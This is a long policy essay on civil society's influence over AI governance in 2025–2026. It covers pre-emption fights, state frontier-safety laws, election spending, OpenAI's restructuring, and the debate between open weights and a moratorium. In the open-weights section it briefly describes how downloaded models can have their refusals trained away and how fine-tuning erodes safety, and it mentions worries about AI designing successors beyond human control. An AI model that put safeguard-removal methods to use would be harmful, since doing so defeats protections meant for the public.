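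The administration has kept trying since then, mostly without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers these attempts and the response from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group.

| Date | Attempt to limit state laws | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium in the budget bill | The Senate removed it |
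| Late 2025 | A similar limit in the annual defence bill | Congress left it out |
| 11 December 2025 | Executive order creating a task force to sue states, and denying some broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws | The Justice Department sued over Colorado's law |
| 20 March 2026 | White House request for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Congress had not enacted one by late November |
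| 1 July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposal to treat laws like Colorado's as overridden where they conflict with federal rules | The commission asked for public comments |

EPIC has argued each time that the administration lacks the authority to override state law. Its president, Alan Butler, wrote that a U.S. president cannot "eliminate" state laws, and the group told the FTC that the agency lacks that power too. EPIC's argument is strong because none of the administration's three attempts in the table is a statute, but the courts have not yet settled the question.

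Colorado's 2024 AI Act covered software that affects decisions about jobs, loans and housing, so it would have protected many people who never use AI. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both challenged it in court. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Someone whose rental application is rejected in Denver may learn that software was involved, but the software may not have been checked for errors before it was used.

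The lawsuits may have weakened the law without winning in court. But Polis had doubts about the original act when he signed it, and Colorado had already postponed it once, so the state might have rewritten it anyway.

The groups' position in Congress has improved. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it combined requirements for frontier developers, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection, with a three-year limit on state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Bullock called it the best federal framework yet for frontier AI safety, but thought its sweeping pre-emption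 would make it do more harm than good.

The same two members' later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could keep their protections for minors and their rules for businesses that use AI. On 19 November Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption", under which state laws that protect people more than the federal law does would stay in force.

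Suppose the federal deadline for reporting an incident is 15 days, California's is 72 hours and another state's is 30 days. Under ordinary pre-emption, the deadline becomes 15 days everywhere, and Californians lose protection. Under a federal floor, California keeps its 72 hours and the other state moves to 15 days. The stronger law is harder to identify if one has a shorter deadline and the other covers more kinds of incident, and Congress would have to specify who decides.

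The newer proposal moves towards the weaker pre-emption that non-profits had asked for. But Democrats also won the House in November, which strengthened Trahan's bargaining position more than any open letter could have.

### Three states' frontier safety laws

California, New York and Illinois have enacted safety laws for frontier developers. Advocacy groups played an unusually direct part in California's law, SB 53. Encode and two other non-profits officially sponsored it, which in California means they helped develop the bill and campaigned for it.

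Civil society advocates had wanted a much stronger law than California's SB 53. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and to hire outside auditors every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure and incident reports.

New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only with changes that removed the ban and cut the top penalty to $3 million.

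The groups clearly influenced these laws, since some of them helped write one, but they weren't the only influence. California's expert panel gave Newsom a respectable reason to support a new bill, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before he signed it. Industry opposition probably explains much of what the laws leave out.

These gains can also reach people in other countries. A developer usually sells the same model in California and Kenya, so if a Californian rule leads it to test that model more carefully, Kenyans are safer too. But the legal rights created by Californian law don't extend to Kenyans. SB 53, for example, doesn't require a developer to tell a hospital in Nairobi about an incident.

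The laws' chief sponsors no longer think that legislation alone will be fast enough. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes et al., 2026), issued on 3 September 2026, the five legislators asked all frontier laboratories to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The laboratories would negotiate it together, and third parties would be able to verify compliance. The legislators said the framework would not replace government action, but that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could currently act.

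The request is odd coming from the legislators who wrote the strongest state laws, because it depends on the voluntary cooperation of the companies they regulate. Company heads signed the White House Accord 26 days later, but under it "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The legislators had asked for something closer to the opposite, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers to a faster rival.

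### The blocked Senate bill

On the same day, 29 September, Senator Mark Warner tried to get the Senate to pass mandatory rules for frontier developers. His bill was the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Warner asked for unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects, and Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected.

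According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have had to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

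Warner said he had made the bill as simple as possible. Its co-sponsor, Brian Schatz, doubted that companies about to go public would put safety ahead of their market value. Cruz replied that the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much power, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and said he was working with senators from both parties on a separate bill about catastrophic risk.

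After the Hugging Face breach, more than 40 organisations complained about voluntary commitments. The bill came from senators, but it would have addressed that complaint. It never came to an ordinary vote, so its failure does not show that most senators disagreed with the organisations.

The bipartisan negotiations had also stalled, and senators might not introduce a joint bill before the November election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Two weeks earlier, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the negotiators were considering a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. Their draft would also have overridden state laws, so groups that want both strong federal rules and strong state laws may have to choose between them.

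On 30 September, Cruz also blocked a bill from Blackburn, a fellow Republican. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that the bill would have let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes. It would have been especially useful to people like Daniel, whose classmate made sexual images of him, because a right to sue doesn't depend on which model the culprit used.

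If Warner's bill had passed, the tests could have protected people in every country where the developers sold their models. The bill might also have delayed new models for all of those people.

### Political spending in the 2026 elections

AI companies and investors have also tried to influence which lawmakers write the rules, mainly through super PACs. These political groups may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. The largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, wants a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws.

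Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* records that the network raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million on 50 races. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave $50 million through its two founders, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million. These figures leave out an affiliated non-profit, Build American AI, which doesn't have to name its donors.

The network's main rival is Public First, which supports candidates who want more AI regulation. WYSU (2026) describes the two networks as direct opponents. By June, groups described as "pro-safety" had spent nearly $28 million and "pro-innovation" groups $22 million, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First Action, part of Public First's network, so the contest was not simply between civil society and industry, and a victory for regulation could also be a victory for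 one developer over another.

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that they spent $21.3 million for or against him in the Democratic primary. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million of that opposing him, which implies that his supporters spent about $13 million. He lost, which shows that outspending the industry isn't always enough. The result doesn't show that voters rejected AI regulation, because they were choosing among several candidates for many reasons.

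The industry did badly in the general election. It spent $5.2 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost. Public First, which had an obvious interest in saying so, called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation.

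Super PACs can make their record look better by supporting candidates who are almost certain to win. If a group backs 20 candidates who each already have a 95% chance of winning, it should expect 19 victories even if its money has no effect. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calculates that cryptocurrency and AI super PACs spent a combined $250 million on the elections. They won all the safe races, but in competitive races most of their money went to candidates who lost.

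Political money can affect legislation even when nobody spends it. About a week before the vote, Leading the Future still had $34 million, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge's (2026) analysis of the networks' spending for The Intercept. A state legislator who saw what happened to Bores may decide not to introduce bills on AI. It would be almost impossible to count the bills withheld for this reason.

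The same analysis found that the network had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Voters have a harder time judging an advertisement's claims about AI if they can't see who paid for it.

### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began as a non-profit, which later set up a business under its control. In December 2024 the company proposed to end that control so that it could raise money more easily. The non-profit would have received shares in the business and become an ordinary charity.

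Dozens of Californian non-profits, foundations and labour groups asked the state's attorney general to intervene. They argued that OpenAI's assets belonged to the public because the company had built them as a charity, and wanted an independent charity to receive their full value. In April 2025, former OpenAI employees, legal scholars and AI researchers published a separate letter arguing that money could not make up for losing the non-profit's control, which was meant to keep safety ahead of profit.

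OpenAI announced in May that its non-profit would stay in control, saying it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Few campaigns get such a direct acknowledgement from the company they opposed. But the two attorneys general could have gone to court, and OpenAI may have preferred to say that it had listened to the community than that it had given in to prosecutors. The campaigners probably had the most influence by giving the attorneys general legal arguments and public support.

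The attorneys general allowed a revised plan in October 2025, with several conditions. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model. On safety and security questions, directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' interests.

These conditions are stronger than a voluntary promise, but they may not make the foundation independent in practice. When the new structure began, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. The power over releases did little to prevent the Hugging Face breach, which began in an internal test.

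The foundation received about 26% of the company, a stake worth roughly $130 billion at the time. It said it would spend $25 billion on health and on making society more resilient to AI, but gave no deadline. Its first large round of grants, in December 2025, gave $40.5 million to 208 non-profits, an average of about $195,000 each. The grants came from a $50 million fund, equal to 0.2% of the $25 billion.

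Only American organisations could apply to that fund, so groups in other countries could not benefit directly. A youth group in Ohio could benefit even if none of its members used AI. If the foundation pays for a new medicine or better defences against epidemics, people outside the United States may gain more from that than from the grants. Any safety gains that the attorneys general secured should also reach people in other countries, because OpenAI's models can affect them.

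### Brazil and Europe

Brazil's lower house passed a brief AI bill in 2021 that left much of the responsibility to companies. Lawyers and civil society groups objected, and the Senate started again with a more demanding bill, 2338/2023, which it passed in December 2024. The new bill would set stricter rules for riskier systems and let people challenge automated decisions and ask for explanations of them.

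CIVICUS credits civil society with defeating the first approach. Its evidence is a statement by the campaigning coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede and an interview with a Brazilian researcher, who said that the original draft "was really favored by the industry". Both know the subject well, but neither is neutral about how much the campaign mattered. The Senate had appointed a commission of legal experts to draft a new text, and the European Union was writing a similar law, so Brazil might have moved in that direction even with a much smaller campaign.

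The coalition was not satisfied, and in December 2025 it called for more transparency and a larger role for civil society in the debate. The bill was still waiting for final approval in the spring of 2026, so the groups' improvements to the draft did not yet protect people whom facial recognition cameras had mistaken for criminals. CIVICUS reported that companies had increased their pressure on lawmakers. The Senate had already removed social media algorithms from the list of high-risk systems.

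A coalition of 150 organisations campaigned, with some success, for human rights protections in the EU's AI Act, which bans some uses of AI. But the Act has broad exceptions for defence, policing and migration, so it gives the least protection to some of the people who have the least choice about whether AI affects them. The European Commission has since proposed delaying parts of the Act and weakening some safeguards, under pressure from the technology industry and the Trump administration, so the groups now have to use their time to defend the protections they won.

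Some smaller campaigns may do more for people who don't use AI. In Slovenia, the group Danes je nov dan says its advocacy led to a commitment to create a public register of AI systems. If the register is complete, a benefit claimant could use it to find out whether software had assessed her. Argentine groups formally requested information about a government security unit that uses AI to watch social media, but the government didn't answer.

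### Child safety and the UN dialogue

American child-safety advocates have won an exception in several of the pre-emption proposals. The December 2025 executive order said the administration's planned federal law should not override state child-safety laws, and the FRONTIER Act would also preserve protections for minors. The groups that campaigned against the 2025 moratorium probably helped secure these exceptions. The exceptions are also easy for politicians to accept, since few would want to tell parents that a state can no longer regulate chatbots for children.

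A law in California or Utah does not directly protect a child in Kampala. Civil society groups can address many governments at once through the United Nations, which held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. But the dialogue cannot make law, so a child-safety coalition that persuaded every delegate would still need each country to pass its own rules, or a developer to apply the same protections everywhere.

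Many of the groups that work with children in poorer countries would also have trouble taking part. Civil society organisations had asked for a stronger role in the dialogue in April. A Nigerian group told CIVICUS that even when organisations like it are invited, companies often dominate the discussion. Online meetings save the cost of a flight and a visa, but a group in South Sudan said poor internet connections often kept civil society there out of AI policy discussions.

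## Should frontier models be opened to everyone, or should their development stop?

Civil society groups have drawn opposite conclusions from unequal access to the most capable AI models. Some want developers to publish the weights of capable models, because people who depend on a company's permission can lose access at any time. Others want companies to stop building and selling the most capable models, because people who will never use them still bear the risks. Both camps object to a few companies deciding for everyone else, and some groups hold parts of both positions.

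### What people can do with downloaded weights

When someone uses a closed model, their text goes to computers the developer controls. The developer can read the text, change the model, raise the price or close the account. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on their own machine, where the developer can do none of this. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June, people running downloaded models could keep working.

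Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, defends open models mainly on privacy grounds in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, November 2026). He imagines a dissident in Iran, India or Thailand who needs AI to help her plan a protest overnight. If she asks ChatGPT or Claude, a company receives her plans, which a government could demand or a spy could steal. She can avoid sending them to a company by using a model on her own laptop. She also doesn't need a credit card from a trusted bank, a requirement that Gladstein says excludes billions of people from closed models.

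The foundation has given AI assistants to dozens of activists in the past year. By describing what they wanted to an AI agent, activists have made online museums about political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents, and ways to communicate when the internet is down. These examples come from somebody who promotes the tools, and they don't show how much the activists would have achieved with a closed model or no AI. Still, privacy may matter more than a better answer to a person who could go to prison over one leaked conversation.

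Gladstein concedes that local AI is at an early stage and that models small enough for a phone can't run the agents activists need. A dissident who wants to run a larger model may have to rent machines, and the company that owns them could face the same pressure as OpenAI or Anthropic. The police can also seize her laptop or infect it with spyware.

An activist's government can download an open model too. Gladstein responds that authoritarian states, particularly China, already use AI for surveillance and censorship, so activists need AI to fight back. This argument is convincing for China, which has its own leading developers, but less so for a poorer government that could not build a capable model and gets one free.

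Downloading a model also lets people examine and change it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists several uses. A clinic can keep patients' records on its own premises or work without an internet connection. Developers can fine-tune a model or train it further in a language its maker neglected. Researchers can study the parameters to learn how the model produces its answers, which a company's service normally doesn't allow. A rights group can test the model for bias without asking its maker for access.

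Writing for Mozilla in Fortune (2026), Mark Surman argues that this ability to "look under the hood" can make AI safe and accountable. The comparison with a car engine is too generous, because weights are billions of numbers and an expert can't simply read them to see whether a model is biased or has a hidden flaw. Access to the weights makes an investigation possible, but somebody still has to pay for it and know how to do it.

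### Does openness make people independent?

Access Now, an international digital rights group, sees openness mainly as a way for people to gain control over AI. In *Openness in AI development*, Giandana Gigena (2026) calls it "a path to long-term independence" and points to existing initiatives that can give people more agency. Gigena had explained the reasoning at the United Nations in July, in Access Now's *Oral statement at the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). Countries outside the rich world have long depended on others' expertise. If developers shared models meaningfully, engineers in those countries could build their own technical capacity and later depend less on foreign companies.

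Access Now's argument covers a longer period than Gladstein's. A free subscription would let a Kenyan hospital use a model this year, but the hospital would still depend on the company next year. If Kenyan engineers learn to adapt and run a model, they can keep a service going after the company raises its price or leaves the country. Access Now also asked for "necessary safeguards" alongside openness, so it was not asking developers to publish everything.

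However, open weights may not be enough to make people independent of a model's developers. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* distinguishes open weights from open-source AI, whose developers also share code and information about the training data. Without these, people who build on a model can't fully examine the choices its developers made. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) warns that access alone doesn't give people the knowledge to steer or replace a model.

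The best open-weight models are Chinese, and Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that adopting them uncritically "simply substitutes one dependency for another". But this differs from depending on a foreign supplier's closed model, because Moonshot can't switch off a copy of its Kimi K3.1 Pro that is already running in Nairobi, although it can decide whether to publish the next version.

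Latin America's own language model, Latam-GPT, is an early test of the argument. Tech Policy Press' sceptical article *What does AI sovereignty mean for Latin America* predicts that people will choose the dominant models if Latam-GPT can't compete, and asks who will have the infrastructure to build on it. Latam-GPT's supporters reply that the fair comparison is with a region that only consumes other people's AI. The supporters will have good evidence if, in five years, local teams are maintaining useful services that they can move from one model to another. If most of those services have closed or gone back to American companies, the sceptics will have been right.

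### Why developers can't take a release back

A developer can release a closed model's weights later, but it can't recall them once people have copied them. If Anthropic discovers that criminals are misusing Claude, it can suspend their accounts, add a filter or withdraw the model. The developer of an open model can publish a safer version and ask users to switch, but criminals have no reason to do so.

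People who download an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. A model refuses dangerous requests because its developer trained it to, and more training can undo that. Only one person needs the skill to do this, because that person can share the altered model with everyone else. The developer can't see how people use the copies or trace an attack to one of them. People can also remove any hidden marker that identifies images as AI-made. This makes it harder for victims to get images taken down, such as the sexual images that Daniel's classmate made of him with an open-weight model.

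Careful users can weaken safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on common, harmless data made models less safe. A clinic that fine-tunes a model to answer in Hausa could therefore make it more likely to give dangerous advice, and might not notice unless it repeats the safety tests.

Size gives the largest models some protection against misuse because few people can run or retrain them. The framework therefore expects misuse of these models mainly by groups with money and expertise. It leaves out loss of control, citing no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes this more likely. One of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, develops open-weight models and so has an interest in their acceptance. Even so, the framework recommends that developers act on warning signs earlier for an open-weight model than for a closed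 one.

### Marginal risk

Whether a release is too dangerous depends on its marginal risk, which is the danger it adds to what criminals could do with tools already available. Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 successful attacks a year with existing tools, and would carry out 1,050 after a developer publishes a new model. The marginal risk is 50 attacks a year, even if they use the new model for all 1,050.

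If a rival will publish an equally capable model three months later anyway, the first release only makes the extra attacks start sooner, which adds about 12 attacks. Supporters of openness can fairly object when a government restricts a model that adds almost nothing to what people can already download.

This reasoning can also make a dangerous trend look harmless. If ten releases in a row each add 5%, the 1,000 attacks become about 1,630, although no single release adds more than about 80. Every developer can also say that a rival would have published soon. A government could guard against this by comparing each model with what was available on a fixed date as well as with its latest rivals.

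Whether Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is less capable at hacking depends on which model it is compared with. Moonshot left cyberattack material out of its training to limit misuse. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, but the previous Kimi model had scored 33%.

The released version of Kimi K3.1 Pro is 48 points more capable at hacking than its predecessor. Without filtering, the improvement would have been 57.5 points, so filtering removed 9.5 points, or only about a sixth of it. Moonshot gave up some ability for safety, but it still gave everyone a much better hacking tool than its last model.

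To estimate the marginal risk, researchers would also need the scores of other open-weight models available on 4 November, when Moonshot published Kimi's weights. Kimi added very little if the best of them had already scored 80%, but a lot if the best had scored 50%. A test score is only a rough guide to harm, since a criminal also needs a target, a motive and a way to profit.

Filtering a model's training data is harder to undo than teaching the model to refuse. An attacker who removes a refusal gets back an ability the model already had, whereas an attacker who wants missing knowledge has to find suitable material and train the model on it. A well-funded gang might manage that. But a hospital that wants to test its own defences also finds the filtered model less useful, and it is less likely than the gang to retrain it.

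### Releasing a model in stages

Developers don't have to choose between secrecy and immediate publication. They can widen access in stages and stop if they find a serious problem.

| Stage | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal testing | Staff and invited evaluators | Repair or abandon the model |
| Public service | Anyone with an account | Monitor use, block requests, withdraw the model |
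| Restricted weights | Approved universities, hospitals or security teams | Refuse new applicants and enforce contracts |
| Open weights | Anyone | Publish a new version and ask people to switch |

OpenAI released its GPT-2 language model in stages in 2019, publishing four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service on 23 October and published the weights 12 days later. That delay was probably too short for outside groups to test the model thoroughly and persuade Moonshot to change its plans.

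Tse and colleagues propose that developers consider four things before releasing a model: where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it would enable them to do, and how well society could cope. The last matters most for cyber-poor organisations. A bank may be ready for a model that is good at hacking long before a rural water utility is, so a developer that waits until society is ready has to decide which organisations to wait for.

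Weights restricted to approved organisations can easily leak. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them online. Requiring approval also recreates the problem openness is supposed to solve, since the applicants most likely to qualify are large, well known and near the developer. Applicants would also have to give a review panel their names and reasons, which Gladstein's dissident would be unlikely to want to do.

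The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that defines what counts as open-source software, would rather have governments evaluate and label open models than keep them out of their markets. In *Openness Made All of This Possible*, it objects to companies asking the US government to shut the global open-source ecosystem out of the American market. A ban in one country would keep a model from law-abiding hospitals there without taking it away from criminals elsewhere. Labels wouldn't stop criminals either, though they would help hospitals choose a model.

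### The call for a moratorium

On 29 September 2026, more than 60 civil society organisations and experts called for an immediate global moratorium on frontier AI, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. The signatories include members of IFEX, an international network of groups that defend free expression. One of them, the Nigerian press freedom group Media Rights Agenda, published the text in *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026). Other signatories work on labour rights, racial and gender justice, education and the environment, so the call did not come only from groups concerned about extinction.

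The signatories asked three groups to act. Governments should ban the development, financing and sale of frontier models and start negotiating a binding agreement. Companies should stop developing, deploying and selling them at once. Investors should pause their financing and press the companies they own to comply. The moratorium would end only after five conditions were met:

- Independent assessors certify each model against international safety and human rights standards, and confirm that its developer can contain it and shut it down.
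- Companies disclose their spending on safety, serious incidents and failed tests.
- Companies have to prevent harm to people and the environment throughout their supply chains, and executives can face criminal liability.
- Governments prohibit abilities that nobody can reliably control, including runaway self-improvement by AI.
- Strict controls apply to AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

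The signatories wanted this for the sake of the public, who have not agreed to the risks. They objected to a few companies deciding how much danger everyone else has to live with. They cited a possible threat to humanity's existence and harms AI already causes, such as fraud, surveillance, misinformation and the loss of entry-level jobs.

The call's strongest argument is about consent. Teresa, who has never been online, has no say in whether a company should train a more dangerous model, and campaigning for cheaper access would not give her one. Experience also supports the signatories' distrust of voluntary promises. OpenAI let its tests continue after two internal alerts, and the White House Accord gives the public no right to read an auditor's findings.

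A halt would do less to reduce the present harms they list. Fraudsters can get by with models that are a year or two old, and a welfare office may use software that was never at the frontier. The halt might keep these harms from getting worse, but the moratorium's conditions would do more to reduce them.

The signatories also defined frontier AI broadly, as advanced or autonomous models "that have the potential to cause severe or widespread harm". This definition could include models that millions of people already use. Read literally, a ban on deployment would take Mythos away from the companies using it to repair hospital software, while anybody with a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro could keep it. A moratorium on training new models or an exception for defence would avoid this problem.

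### Red lines and a slower pace

An earlier campaign asked governments to ban particular dangers and leave the rest of AI development alone. Its organisers launched it on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly (Global Call for AI Red Lines, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement*, 2025). They wanted governments to agree on limits, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Examples of these dangers include AI command of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance and the impersonation of people (The Star, *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN*, 2025).

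Over 70 organisations backed the call, as did former presidents and ministers from countries such as Colombia, Italy and Taiwan, according to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*. They suggested that individual countries could adopt red lines first, scientists could publish standards for checking them, and governments could negotiate a treaty later. Media Rights Agenda signed both this call and the moratorium call. The moratorium call came three months before the deadline, and its signatories were still asking governments to begin negotiating a binding agreement.

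Red lines would restrict ordinary users less than a moratorium, since a ban on AI command of nuclear weapons wouldn't stop anyone from using a chatbot. Red lines are harder to apply to abilities that also have good uses. The skill that lets a model break into a hospital's computers also lets it find the flaw that the hospital needs to fix, so a red line against cyberattacks has to depend on what people do with the model.

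On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies made a weaker request in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

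The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don’t want a pause" but want to be able to have one later. They were particularly worried about AI that designs its own successors faster than people can understand or control them.

On 12 September, Amodei went further and called for companies to coordinate a slowdown. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly supported the idea, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI* (2026). The moratorium's signatories took such statements as an admission that safeguards had fallen behind.

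Fight for the Future, an American digital rights group, was more suspicious. In *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), the group's director, Evan Greer, rejected self-regulation by "self-interested billionaires" but accepted their warning that the technology was dangerous. Greer wanted strict regulation that would hold companies accountable for past harm and prevent more.

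### What a halt would cost people who have least

Delaying AI's benefits could hurt poor people most, because rich people have better substitutes. If a better medical or legal assistant arrives two years late, someone who can pay for a doctor and a lawyer loses little, while someone who lives a day's travel from the nearest doctor may lose a great deal.

Suppose a new model would save 5,000 lives a year in poorer countries, and a halt would delay it by two years. The delay would lead to 10,000 deaths that the model would have prevented. Suppose the halt would also lower the chance of a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people in those countries. If it lowered that chance by more than 1 in 10,000, it would prevent more deaths on average than the delay caused. Nobody can measure the model's benefit or the reduction in risk well, and small changes in the assumptions reverse the answer,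 so concern for the poorest people can support either halting or continuing development.

The estimate of 5,000 lives also assumes that the benefits would arrive quickly. Many of the people concerned lack electricity or an internet connection, which a better model wouldn't provide. During a halt on new frontier models, charities could still bring existing models to more clinics and retrain small models in African languages. Much of the help people lack today may depend more on this work than on the next model.

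A halt could do more damage where language is concerned. In African languages, OpenAI's low-cost GPT-5.6 Luna did far better on the AfriGuard safety test than Google's small open-weight Gemma. A broad ban on deployment might include Luna, since OpenAI treats it as highly capable in cybersecurity and biology. Swahili speakers would then lose a model that answers them safely and be left with Gemma, which often doesn't. If the ban applied only to new training, they would keep Luna but might wait longer for a better model.

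### Does defence keep up with attack?

Supporters of open weights expect defenders to gain at least as much as attackers from a capable model. Their opponents expect attackers to gain more, because an attacker needs only one flaw and can act on it at once. The August open letter from OpenAI and more than 100 other signatories supports part of each view. The signatories warned of a coming wave of AI-driven attacks with little time to prepare, and said AI companies should give hospitals and infrastructure providers their best models, according to The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026).

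The answer depends on how long people are exposed to security flaws. A hypothetical clinic, for example, is exposed to a newly discovered flaw from the day attackers can exploit it until the day the clinic installs a patch.

| | Attackers can exploit the flaw | Clinic installs the patch | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | Day 10 | Day 90 | 80 |
| After it, if the model speeds up repairs | Day 1 | Day 40 | 39 |
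| After it, if repairs take as long as before | Day 1 | Day 90 | 89 |

If the model speeds up repairs, the clinic becomes safer even though attackers work ten times as fast as before. If the clinic has nobody to install patches, the model only makes it less safe. The same release could therefore protect a large technology company, which may have staff to install patches, and endanger a rural water utility, which may not.

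Researchers could test this by recording how long small hospitals and utilities take to install security fixes, and how often attackers get in first, before and after each major open-weight release. They could start with Kimi K3.1 Pro. If installation times fell at these organisations as well as at large ones, the case for openness would be much stronger. If successful attacks on them rose soon after each release, and investigators found open-weight models on the attackers' machines, developers should keep the most capable hacking models closed for longer. A rise in attacks alone would be weak evidence, because attackers also use closed models and many other tools.

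### Would a halt preserve the leaders' advantage?

A halt could leave today's leading companies ahead for as long as it lasted. If everyone stopped training on the same day, closed models would keep their lead of several months over open-weight ones. Companies could also keep using unreleased models internally, unless the rules covered internal use. Anthropic and OpenAI might then face no new competitors, which is one reason to be cautious when their leaders propose a slowdown.

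By contrast, if governments limited how capable a model could be but let everyone develop models up to that limit, other developers would catch up with the leaders. With a lag of about four months, open-weight models might reach the limit within half a year. That would narrow the access gap, but governments would need to set the limit at a level they were willing to let anyone download.

Openness can also serve large companies. More than 150 companies, including Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter supporting American open-weight models. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced the letter, and Nvidia can sell chips to anyone who runs a model, whoever made it. Scott (2026) argues in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* that two seemingly opposed industry letters point toward the same future. A company's support for openness or caution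 is therefore weak evidence that the policy would help people without access.

The terms of an actual proposal would give better evidence of how a halt would affect people without access to the most capable models. They would need to know whether it covers developers' internal use of their models, whether smaller developers can catch up, and what happens to prices. If a halt began, independent auditors could check every few months whether the leading developers' private models were still improving. If they were, the halt would be widening the unseen gap between those models and the ones available to the public.

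### Who would enforce it?

No company wants to stop alone and lose customers to a less careful rival, and many American officials fear that a pause would help China. Nolan reports that some experts therefore favour an agreement like those on nuclear weapons, in which each side accepts limits and can check that the other keeps to them. The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) also calls for shared verification to make a coordinated slowdown possible.

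Inspectors could look for the large data centres needed to train frontier models, which use a great deal of electricity and thousands of specialised chips that few companies make. But a limit on computing power gets weaker as training methods improve. Suppose the limit is 100 units and a dangerous model needs 300. If the computing needed falls by two-thirds each year, developers can train that model within the limit a year later. The inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit, and it would apply to more and more data centres.

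Governments could do little about weights that people have already downloaded. A criminal who retrains Kimi K3.1 Pro on a few rented machines would be very hard to distinguish from a university doing research. This gives governments a reason to decide about a halt before developers publish more capable weights, because they can permit a release later but can't reverse one.

Staged release, like a halt to development, depends on the cooperation of even the least careful capable developer, wherever it is based. If nine developers hold back their weights, a tenth can still publish an equally capable model the next day.

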